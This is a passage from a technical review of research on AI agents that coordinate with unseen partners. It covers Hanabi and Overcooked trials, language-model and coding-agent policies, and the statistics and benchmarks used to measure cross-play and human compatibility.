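The first step improves the clone. Before each move, a search program estimates the value of each possible action and shifts the clone's probabilities towards the better ones, as in the formula with $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ gives a strong player with recognisably human habits, and a large one gives a player closer to the average person in the records, so varying $\lambda$ produces players with a range of skill. The second step trains a best response to these players, with a penalty for straying from human play. The third step adds regularised search during the game itself, to help in situations that training did not cover.

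The penalty matters even though the training partners already resemble people. A best response trained without it may learn to give a strange hint that happens to make the clone play the right card. That hint would puzzle a person, and the penalty discourages the agent from using it.

Hu, Wu and colleagues tested the agent in two large experiments. In the first, it played with people of varied skill it had never played with before, and did better than expert human players in the same role. In the second, experts played repeatedly with the regularised agent and with a plain best response to a clone, and did better with the regularised agent. The second experiment is the more useful test of the method because both agents learned from human games, but only the regularised one had the extra steps.

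### Proxy bots for Hanabi

Few laboratories can recruit enough Hanabi players for trials like these, and nobody can repeat a trial with the same people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore set up the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, in which agents play with human proxy bots, which stand in for people. According to Chirra and colleagues, the bots learned from over 147,000 human games.

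After cloning, the designers improved the bots by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from human play. This makes the bots less likely to lose a game through the kind of mistake clones make in unfamiliar situations. They average 23.80 points with each other. Clone Bot, the older proxy from the work on off-belief learning, averages nearly three points less when it plays with itself.

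Competitors get only 3,079 human games, about 2% of the total, because the designers wanted methods that can learn from little data. They also keep the bots used as test partners on their own server, so nobody can train an agent directly against them. Of the methods the designers tried at first, off-belief learning did best in two-player games. It uses no human games, so the small public dataset was evidently not enough to make up for a poorer training method.

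Scores depend on the choice of proxy. Level-4 off-belief agents scored about three points higher with these bots than with Clone Bot. In Chirra and colleagues' tests with the newer bots, ordinary self-play agents scored 13.60, two points more than high-entropy agents, although the latter are far more compatible with each other. Good cross-play between training seeds therefore does not guarantee good play with human-like partners.

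Most Hanabi agents can only play with the number of players they trained for, because a network with fixed inputs and outputs can't take in an extra hand of cards. The agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) reads the state of the game and the possible actions as text, so it can play with two to five players and apply what it learns in one setting to another. It could also cooperate with different kinds of learned agents that could not cooperate with each other. This is encouraging but only indirect evidence about how it would play with people, because the partners were programs.

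### Why scores and preferences come apart

In Siu and colleagues' trial, people strongly preferred one of two partners that scored about the same. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* reports a milder case. People preferred the clone-trained agent to agents from population play, although teams with it did not deliver significantly more soups.

One reason is that the score is for the whole team, and people can make up for a poor partner. If a person delivers four soups while the agent stands in a corner, the team scores the same as a pair who deliver two each. Asking the person would probably reveal that they had to do twice as much work in the first case.

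People also care about being able to predict their partner. After the trial of generative models, participants complained about agents that moved onions around for no obvious reason and praised agents that seemed deliberate or that copied their habit of leaving onions on the counter. In the kitchen with tomatoes, the agent trained with a generative model of human games scored lower than the clone-trained agent but got better ratings.

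People may also want a result that the score doesn't reward, like the players who preferred to cook tomatoes. An agent that keeps adding onions because they earn more points has misjudged what its partner is trying to do. Yu and colleagues therefore use people's judgements, not the score, as their main measure.

A rating given after one minute of play may partly reflect how well the game happened to go. Preferences can also show a weaker difference between agents than scores do. The Fictitious Co-Play agent's lead over the clone-trained agent was highly significant in soups delivered ($p < 0.001$), but only just significant in preferences ($p = 0.047$).

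### Small samples and short sessions

Most Overcooked trials test how people play with an agent they have just met. In the Fictitious Co-Play trial, each participant played four one-minute games in each kitchen, with a different kind of agent every time. This design suits the zero-shot problem, but it gives a person and an agent little time to develop a convention, and it can't show whether people would come to trust an agent or tire of it. An exception is the study by Hu, Wu and colleagues, in which experts played repeatedly with the agents.

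Many participants were also still learning the game. In the trial of generative models, about half said they were new to Overcooked, and scores rose during the session. Randomising the order of the agents keeps this improvement from favouring any one of them. But beginners may do best with an agent that takes over most of the work, which might not be true of experienced players.

The number of participants can make a result look more precise than it is. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) reports a trial with 130 students, but each student played with the new agent and only one of four rivals, so about 32 students played with each rival. Yu and colleagues had about 12 people per kitchen. In the trials of generative models and state blocking, people played with agents from only five training runs per method. More participants would give a better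 estimate of how good those five agents are, but not of how much an agent from another training run might differ.

Finding no significant difference in a small trial doesn't show that two agents are equally good. Siu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against a large advantage for the learned agent than against a small one.

Few trials show how an agent compares with a good human partner. Sarkar and colleagues tried to make this comparison when they tested CoMeDi. In their trial, 25 paid participants played 20 games with four agents. Eight people also played in person with an expert who had trained to adapt to different styles. But they played with the expert after all the agents, so if they did better with the expert, practice could explain part of the difference.

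## Language models as partners

The agents in these trials learned to cooperate from rewards, from other agents or from recorded games. A language model starts with far more information, because its training text is full of evidence about what people find obvious. It can use the names of things, which Hu and colleagues deliberately left out of the lever game. It can also follow a written convention, so players who have never trained together can use the same one.

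In an early example, InstructRL (2023), Hengyuan Hu and Dorsa Sadigh used a language model to steer a reinforcement-learning agent towards simple hint conventions in Hanabi. In later systems, the language model played the game itself. Chirra and colleagues cite two-player self-play scores of 13.33 for *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe and colleagues, 2025) and 17.5 for a system from 2026. Both systems relied on software built specially around the model, and independently developed agents are unlikely to share that software.

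### Focal points in more than 20 models

Aharon and colleagues gave language models the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people. They tested more than 20 models and based their main comparison on seven from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. To compare questions with different numbers of options, the researchers multiplied the coordination index $c$ by the number of options $k$:

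$$C = k\,c.$$

Random answers give a $C$ of about 1, and complete agreement gives $k$.

The models agreed with each other more than people did when the task was only to pick an option. When the task was to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. For example, people trying to match on one of five times of the week mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

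A prompt that placed the model in Nottingham, with a partner from the same city, raised agreement to the human level or above. On the question about times, nearly every answer became Saturday night and $C$ rose to 4.74 out of 5. The original prompt had described the partner as another language model, so the gain may come from the mention of Nottingham, the switch to a human partner, or both.

Models can agree with each other and still fail to match a person. When asked to choose between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first on the list. When the prompt recommended the option least like the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. With that prompt, the models' $C$ was 2.86, almost the same as the human 2.88, but a person who chose Florida would hardly ever have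 matched them.

More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option, although the order was random. Choosing the first option works only if both players see the options in the same order.

In another game, models played against the recorded choices of students. Each side assigned numbered discs on a board to one player or the other, and both lost points on any disc they disagreed about. The students' side averaged 32.0 points with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B, while each model earned about 28.5. The larger model was evidently better at avoiding disputes without scoring lower itself.

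### Clashing codes in small games

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on nine small games, each built around one difficulty. Some agents chose an action on each turn, while others read the rules once and wrote a program for both players. All were told they would play with independently developed partners.

In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can pay to show Bob the pet, which guarantees 5 points, or use a free light whose meaning they have never agreed on. The table gives the average scores of the written programs.

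| Model | Program with itself | Separate programs from the same model | Programs from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Every model fell below 5 with the others. The middle column's figures are rough because they rest on only three pairs of programs per model. Many programs tried to match the words in alphabetical order. A common version linked "cat" with "on" by putting "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which links "cat" with "off". In German the order of the animals is reversed, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

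The agents that acted turn by turn made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better than the other, then settled on turning the light on for a cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called turning it on for a dog the "natural convention". Some models turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use it to tell which animal it was. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 showed the pet about 5% of the time, down from 75%, and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw.

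Newer models are not reliably better at this. With the most reasoning, Claude Opus 5 showed the pet 74% of the time, compared with 49% for Grok 4.5 and 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the least reasoning, Opus 5 never showed it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always showed it.

The names of actions can also help partners choose between equally good conventions, but they can lead partners away from the convention that pays best. In a game called Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and chooses A, B or C, which the second player sees. B guarantees 8 points if the second player replies sensibly, while a shared code using A and C can earn 10. In one version, two opposite codes are equally good. Nearly all the programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 together. A method that ignores names could do no better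 than 8. In the original version, only the reverse code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, always earns 10. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, so programs from different models averaged 6.48 together.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short set of written principles. Under these principles, an agent should avoid any signal or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. Independent developers could agree on such principles in advance, like the learning rule in the original zero-shot problem. With the principles, turn-by-turn agents from four different models scored exactly 5 in every pairing in cat-and-dog, and the average score between programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

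The same principles lowered scores when the partners had time to build a convention. In a ten-round version of the game, taking the safe option every round, which means giving up points for certainty, earns 50. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both models played safe every round and scored 50. They avoided disastrous games but missed the chance to develop a code they could have worked out together.

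### OvercookedV2 and Yokai

Gessler and colleagues designed the OvercookedV2 kitchens to test this kind of choice over a longer game. Only one cook can see the recipe, which may change after a delivery, and each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The right dish earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. There are three kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, at a cost of 5 points.
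- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the agents find out whether a delivery was correct. They have to try out signals, such as an item left on a counter, and learn from the deliveries what the signals mean.
- In Demo Cook, they have neither a button nor this feedback. The informed cook can put the first ingredient in a shared pot, and the other cook has to infer the dish from it.

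Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models with tools to write, run and revise programs. In each run, the agent had two hours to write a policy as code. It was told to aim for a high score with independently written partners, but it could test its policy only in self-play or with partners it wrote itself. Separate runs had differently worded prompts and no access to each other's work. The finished policies played without using the language model.

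These are the average cross-play scores between separate runs:

| Method | Grounded, simple | Grounded, ring | Test-time, simple | Test-time, wide | Demo, simple | Demo, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 | −12 | −81 | −30 | 36 | 40 |
| Self-play, extra starting states | −17 | −16 | −55 | −12 | 112 | 60 |
| Other-play | 4 | −9 | −3 | −11 | 47 | 62 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 46 | 6 | 6 | 23 | 1 | 13 |
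| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 | 133 | 155 | 202 | 174 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 130 | 130 | 168 | 120 | 197 | 193 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 137 | 150 | 155 | 177 | 191 | 211 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 130 | 172 | 218 | 196 | 203 |

All four coding agents beat the earlier methods in every kitchen, usually by a wide margin. In the simple Demo kitchen, they also beat the 132 scored by Benintendi and colleagues' attention-sharing agents, a result that Chirra and colleagues did not include in their comparison. In the wide test-time kitchen, Opus 5 policies still scored lower with each other (120) than with themselves (209). Some weaker models did much worse there, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 4, but the older GPT-5.5 scored 195.

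One of GPT-6 Astra's test-time policies shows how a code can form during play. The informed cook can leave markers on three counters, which gives eight patterns, and the program keeps a list of ways the partner might read them. When the partner starts a dish, the program multiplies the probability of each reading by 0.98 if it predicted that ingredient, by 0.35 if it predicted no response and by 0.02 otherwise. If two readings were equally likely and one predicted the right ingredient while the other predicted a different one, the first would become 49 times as likely as the second. The program picks the pattern most likely to produce the right dish. Before each update, it mixes 15% of its original probabilities back in so that it can follow a partner who changes the code.

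This resembles the partner-type method from ad hoc teamwork. The same policy also adapts when it plays the other cook. If the markers change while a dish is under way and stay changed, the policy treats the change as a correction.

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its policies. In one simple kitchen used at test time, it made its informed cook switch patterns if the partner did nothing or added the wrong ingredient. According to its log, the policy still failed with a partner that signalled by the number of markers instead of their positions.

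Yokai tests cooperation with less obvious evidence. Players group face-down cards by colour and must also decide when to end the game. The scores below are again for partners from separate runs.

| Version | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
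| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games of the version with nine cards and imperfect memory. One Astra policy treats a partner's moves as tentative evidence. If the partner has already seen two cards and then puts them next to each other, the policy infers that their colours may match, but it doesn't end the game until it has direct evidence.

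### Written conventions in Hanabi

Experienced Hanabi players often agree to follow the H-group conventions, a written system with several levels. At Level 1, players normally discard their oldest unhinted card. A hint about that card may therefore mean to save it, while a hint about any other card usually means to play it. Suppose the red, green and blue stacks are at 3, yellow is at 4 and purple is at 2. If Alice tells Bob that a card he was not about to discard is a 4, he can conclude that it is red, green or blue, because those are the only stacks that need a 4 next.

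Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the Level 1 text with worked examples, and others only the rules of the game. They then paired the policies with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, the program that follows the H-group conventions.

| Agent | Written conventions | Cross-play | With human-like bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | no | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
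| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on Astra | yes | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
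| Hybrid based on Fable | yes | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The text made the biggest difference with Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 in self-play. With the human-like bots, the text slightly lowered the scores of Opus 5 and Fable, perhaps because many of the people in the records did not play by these conventions. A model that reads a convention also may not be able to apply it. With the text, GPT-5.5's self-play score fell from 16.76 to 11.40, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 13.82 to 1.54.

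Without the hybrid method, the written programs stayed well behind reinforcement learning in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that beliefs built up over a long game are hard to write as code. A recurrent network can learn to track them, but it has no direct way to follow a text. The hybrid therefore trains a network in self-play with a large entropy bonus and also rewards it for agreeing with the program. Leaving out the bonus, it maximises

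$$J(\pi, \pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\right],$$

where $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make after history $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The program settles which convention to use, and self-play improves how well the network plays with it. Both hybrids scored higher with Will-Hanabi than Will-Hanabi does with itself.

### Why the two studies disagree

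The coding agents used newer models, but that only partly explains their results. Chirra and colleagues also had models write a policy in one pass, as Hayler and colleagues did. Astra's one-pass policies beat the best reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten settings, all except Hanabi. Revising the policies raised cross-play scores in 25 of 30 comparisons across three models. In the simple Demo kitchen, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 88 to 174. But in the wide test-time kitchen, Astra's one-pass policies scored 185, slightly more than its revised ones.

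Performance also depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely showed the pet in cat-and-dog, but its one-pass policies scored 130 in the simple Grounded kitchen, which offers a similar choice between a private signal and a clear one, pressing a button, that loses 5 points. If the private signal leads to the right dish with probability $p$, it earns $20p - 20(1-p) = 40p - 20$ on average, while pressing the button earns $20 - 5 = 15$. The private signal is better only if $p$ is above 7/8, compared with 3/4 in cat-and-dog. The kitchen also gives the cooks many chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

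The instructions may also have helped. Chirra and colleagues told their agents to avoid private conventions and not to assume that a partner would use the same roles or signals. Hayler and colleagues added similar written principles in only some of their tests. Nobody has yet tested the newer coding agents on cat-and-dog with and without such instructions, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

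### Memory and shared pretraining

The models may have done well because they had read about these benchmarks. Chirra and colleagues asked them to name the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, explain how to coordinate in each and draw the layouts. GPT-6 Astra named none and scored 0 out of 1 on the strategies, while Fable 5.1 named all six and scored 0.35. No model drew a layout exactly. Astra and Fable still had similar cross-play scores, which would be surprising if success came mainly from remembering the benchmark. However, a model might recognise a kitchen from its description without being able to recall it by name.

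New kitchens are a stronger test. Chirra and colleagues designed two, called Block Grid and Pipeline Cook:

| Method | Block Grid, self-play | Block Grid, cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play | Pipeline Cook, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in self-play | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 45 | 64 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
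| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

The coding agents could not have memorized solutions to these kitchens, and most scored about twice as much in cross-play as the self-play agents.

Memory probably matters more in Hanabi. The models correctly answered 83% to 89% of the questions about H-group conventions, though only 42% to 75% of the worked examples. This may be why their policies, even without the text, did better with Will-Hanabi than off-belief learning did. But the text clearly helped. In three-player games, a move called the finesse relies on a player inferring, from a hint given to someone else, that they themselves hold the missing card. Without the text, Astra's policies gave the necessary hint in 0.35% of opportunities, and the move never succeeded. With the text, they gave the hint in 43% of opportunities and completed the move in 32%.

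Shared pretraining is harder to rule out. Two runs of the same model start with identical parameters, which Treutlein and colleagues would not let designers share. Pairings between different companies' models are better evidence, and in OvercookedV2 and Yokai these also scored above the best earlier cross-play results, but the models still learned from much of the same human writing. The cooperation is no less real for that, since strangers who meet at Grand Central Terminal also rely on a common background, but the results may not carry over to partners with a different one. Chirra and colleagues' tests with human-like bots give some reason to expect that people share enough of the models' background for the policies to work with them, but they have not yet tested the policies with people.

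## How coordination with unseen partners is measured

Researchers can't test an agent with every partner it might meet, so they use stand-ins. Agents from other runs of the same program are the easiest to obtain, and people are the hardest.

### Cross-play between seeds

A researcher can train $m$ agents with one method in separate runs, pair them all, and write the scores in a matrix. The entry in row $j$, column $k$ is $J(\pi_1^{(j)}, \pi_2^{(k)})$, the score when the first player comes from run $j$ and the second from run $k$. The self-play scores are on the diagonal, and the average of the other entries is the inter-seed cross-play score.

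The three-action game that Forkel and colleagues use makes a small example. A match on the first or second action scores 2, a clash between them scores −2, and the third action always scores 1. Suppose runs A and B learn to choose the first action, C the second and D the third:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **C** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
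| **D** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play scores average 1.75 and the other 12 entries average 0.17. These averages don't show how much the pairs differ. A and B work perfectly together, C clashes with both, and D earns 1 with everyone. The matrix is symmetric because the two players have the same role. In a kitchen where only one cook can see the recipe, a pair's score may depend on who takes which role, so researchers test both assignments.

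A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't show good coordination if both scores are low. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, agents that Chirra and colleagues trained with a maximum entropy population averaged 1 in both self-play and cross-play. Runs of one program also share a network design, observation encoding and many settings, so they may agree for reasons that don't apply to an outside partner.

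### Why the entries are not independent

Each run affects a whole row and column. If run C had happened to learn the first action instead of the second, four of the 12 entries would have changed from −2 to 2, and the average would have risen from 0.17 to 1.5.

The usual standard error ignores this. It treats the entries as $m(m-1)$ separate observations with standard deviation $s$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m(m-1)}}.$$

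In the example this gives 0.47. Forkel and colleagues point out that the average itself is unbiased but that this estimate of its error is not. Their remedy is to use each run only once. For a two-player game they train $2m$ agents, form $m$ separate pairs, and take each pair's score $X_j$, averaged over both seatings. Then

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} X_j, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(X_j - \hat\mu)^2}.$$

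This takes many runs. Four runs make only two pairs, and the result depends on how they are paired. Pairing A with B and C with D gives an average of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, while pairing A with C and B with D gives an average of −0.5 with a standard error of 1.5. Forkel and colleagues themselves kept the naive formula for their main Hanabi results, partly because a single Hanabi run can take days and partly to match earlier papers.

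Chirra and colleagues use a cheaper correction called the jackknife for their comparisons between models. It leaves out each run in turn, with its whole row and column, and measures how much the average moves:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat\mu_{-i} - \bar\mu)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the average without run $i$ and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages. In the example, the four averages are 0, 0, 1.33 and −0.67, and the standard error is 1.26, over two and a half times the naive figure. Playing more games with the same agents would not reduce it. Forkel and colleagues can simulate 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of runs.

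### Cross-play between algorithms

Agents built by different methods have less in common than agents from separate runs of one program, but when they are paired, their scores are harder to interpret because they may differ in skill as well as in conventions. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, found that when different language models played Hanabi together, their score reliably fell between the models' self-play scores. A difference in skill alone could explain this result. A score below both self-play scores, like that of A and C, suggests that the partners' conventions clash.

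The result also depends on which other agents are in the test. In the example, A averages 0.33 with the other three agents and C averages −1. Adding two more agents that choose the second action lowers A's average to −0.6 and raises C's to 0.2, so C now ranks above A even though neither agent has changed.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) further object in *ZSC-Eval* that some methods train an agent with partners that also appear in the test, which inflates its score. These partners may be members of a training population or copies of the agent itself. Leaving them out gives each method a different set of test partners, which also makes the comparison unfair.

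### Held-out populations

A fixed set of test partners avoids this problem, as long as no method has trained with them. Hanabi researchers were already doing something similar with hand-written bots. In *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017), strong and weak bots each took one seat in a team otherwise made up of copies of another bot.

Many later studies train the test partners by self-play with new seeds. Wang and colleagues found that such partners can behave much like familiar ones. They counted how often agents did things such as picking up an onion, and found that populations with different seeds, settings and network designs behaved much alike. Partners that act at random are unfamiliar, but testing with them doesn't measure how well an agent would do with a skilled partner. Hand-written partners can be skilled and varied, but someone has to write new ones for every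 game.

ZSC-Eval, the toolkit that Wang and colleagues built, generates test partners with hidden rewards. The designer lists events, such as picking up a dish or delivering a soup, and gives each partner the reward

$$r_w(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_e w_e\,\phi_e(s,a),$$

where $\phi_e$ is 1 if event $e$ happens and $w_e$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. At most three of the weights differ from zero. A teammate trains alongside the partner for the ordinary reward, so each run produces a partner and an approximate best response to it. Wang and colleagues generate up to 194 candidates for a kitchen and drop any that can't deliver a soup with their best response.

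They then choose partners whose best responses differ, because two partners can behave differently and still need the same teammate. The program counts the events in each best response's games, which gives a vector $\theta_i$, and searches for the set of partners with the largest determinant

$$\det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j.$$

For two vectors of length 1 with dot product $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. It is 0 if the two best responses behave identically and 1 if they have no events in common. Wang and colleagues also add earlier, less skilled checkpoints of the chosen partners, for a total of 20 or 30 partners per kitchen.

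### Best-response proximity

An average score gives most weight to partners with whom high scores are possible. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\text{proximity} = \frac{J(\pi, \pi_w)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w), \pi_w)}.$$

Suppose the best responses to a skilled and a clumsy partner score 200 and 40. One agent scores 180 with the skilled partner and 10 with the clumsy one, and another scores 150 and 32. The first agent has the higher average score, 95 against 91. But proximity divides each score by the best response's score, which gives the first agent 0.9 and 0.25 and the second 0.75 and 0.8. The second agent therefore has the higher average proximity, 0.775 against 0.575.

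Using this measure, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods did worse with the more skilled half of the test partners. Average scores could easily have led to the opposite conclusion, because skilled partners raise almost any team's score.

Proximity also has weaknesses. If training produces a weak best response, the denominator is too small and the agent looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues also average only the middle half of the results to make the figure more stable, so an agent's scores with its worst quarter of partners could all fall to zero without changing the average. That is a serious drawback if the purpose is to learn whether an agent can be trusted with strangers. The test also includes only habits that can be described using the designer's list of events.

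### Human proxy bots

Human proxy bots are meant to play like people, the partners that matter most. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared their bots with records of human Hanabi games held out of training. The two-player bots' most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, and the three-player bots' did so 43% or 44% of the time. The bots also gave hints about as often as people did and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played. But nobody has yet compared them with people as partners in live games, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation.

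Predicting people's moves is also a different skill from playing with them. On the challenge's two-player leaderboard, a clone trained on the small public dataset predicted human moves better than any other competitor but averaged 2.12 points with the bots. Off-belief learning at level 4 predicted human moves less well but averaged 21.04 points.

Chirra and colleagues tested four kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning, both with these bots and with Will-Hanabi, the hand-written program that follows the H-group conventions:

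| Training | Self-play | Between seeds | With human proxy bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High-entropy agents lose almost no points when they play with agents trained from other seeds, but their score falls by more than half with the human proxy bots and by more than four fifths with Will-Hanabi. A researcher who chose a method by its score between seeds would pick the one that does worst with the human proxy bots. High entropy leads separate training runs to the same way of playing, but nothing in the method makes it match how people play.

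High agreement between seeds is therefore necessary for zero-shot coordination but not sufficient. It is necessary because designers who share only a training method need its separate runs to work together. It may not be necessary for a single agent that has to work with people, since ordinary self-play agents scored higher than high-entropy agents with the human proxy bots. (This lead is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it may be chance.)

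The last two columns also show that a good score with one human-like partner is weak evidence of a good score with another. Level-4 off-belief agents do well with the human proxy bots but fail with Will-Hanabi, even though Will-Hanabi uses H-group conventions and the bots learned from people who use them too. One possible reason is that those people combined the conventions in different ways and at different levels of skill, so the bots had to learn to play with many styles, while Will-Hanabi applies one written version.

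### People

Only trials with people can show how well an agent works with people, but they are too expensive to repeat after every change to an algorithm. For one such trial, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university, kept usable data from 145, and paid each about 59 yuan for 14 one-minute games of Overcooked.

A trial with people can, however, show which tests with artificial partners to trust. Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their scores with people and compared this ranking with those from three kinds of artificial partner. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

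| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy bots | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so small differences mean little. Every test also ranked ordinary self-play last, which raises every correlation except the 1.00. Without self-play in the ranking, the correlation for self-play partners in Counter Circuit drops from 0.10 to −0.80, because the test with those partners ranked the other four methods in nearly reverse order.

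ZSC-Eval may favour Yu and colleagues' hidden-reward method because it builds its test partners in much the same way as that method builds its training partners. People also ranked the method first in Counter Circuit, so its advantage there seems real. In Coordination Ring, it ranked second in ZSC-Eval, while people ranked it third.

### Scoring rules

Suppose one Hanabi team scores 24 in 70% of its games and loses its third life with 12 points in the other 30%, while another team always scores 18. The first team averages 16.8 if a lost game counts as zero and 20.4 if the team keeps its points, so which team ranks higher depends on the scoring rule.

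Chirra and colleagues count a lost game as zero, but Ramesh and colleagues let losing teams keep their points. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that read images, reports both figures, because many models lose all their lives and would otherwise score nothing. In Overcooked, it awards half of a soup's points for steps before delivery, such as adding an onion to a pot, so a team can score without delivering any soup.

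The ranking of methods can also depend on whether scores are compared by mean or median. On Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player leaderboard, where lost games count as zero, Fictitious Co-Play has a slightly higher mean than other-play (14.01 against 13.91), but other-play has the higher median (19 against 16). Other-play evidently does well in most games and fails completely in many others, so which method is better depends on how bad a complete failure would be.

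Results can vary widely even with the same scoring rule. Ramesh and colleagues got an average of 14.2 from the language model DeepSeek-R1 in two-player Hanabi, compared with 6 in an earlier benchmark. They used a different prompt, and the number of games played for the earlier benchmark was not reported.

### Tuning to one benchmark

If a researcher tries ten settings and reports the best cross-play score, that score is partly due to luck. To avoid this, Forkel and colleagues chose an entropy weight of 0.05 for two-player Hanabi, then trained new agents and reported their scores. Dizdarević and colleagues address the same problem by requiring entrants to register in advance and giving each a single run of 1,000 games with the proxy bots.

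Even with these precautions, good results in one game don't show that a method will work in another. In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving as the entropy weight rose to 0.5, ten times the best value for Hanabi. In Yokai, no weight they tried led to both agreement and good play.

An easy test can also make methods look equally good. Wang and colleagues found barely any difference between methods in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, where even ordinary self-play did well. The differences grew when they added more recipes to three of the older kitchens. A larger training population clearly helped only in these harder versions, so someone who tested only on the original kitchens might have concluded that population size hardly matters.

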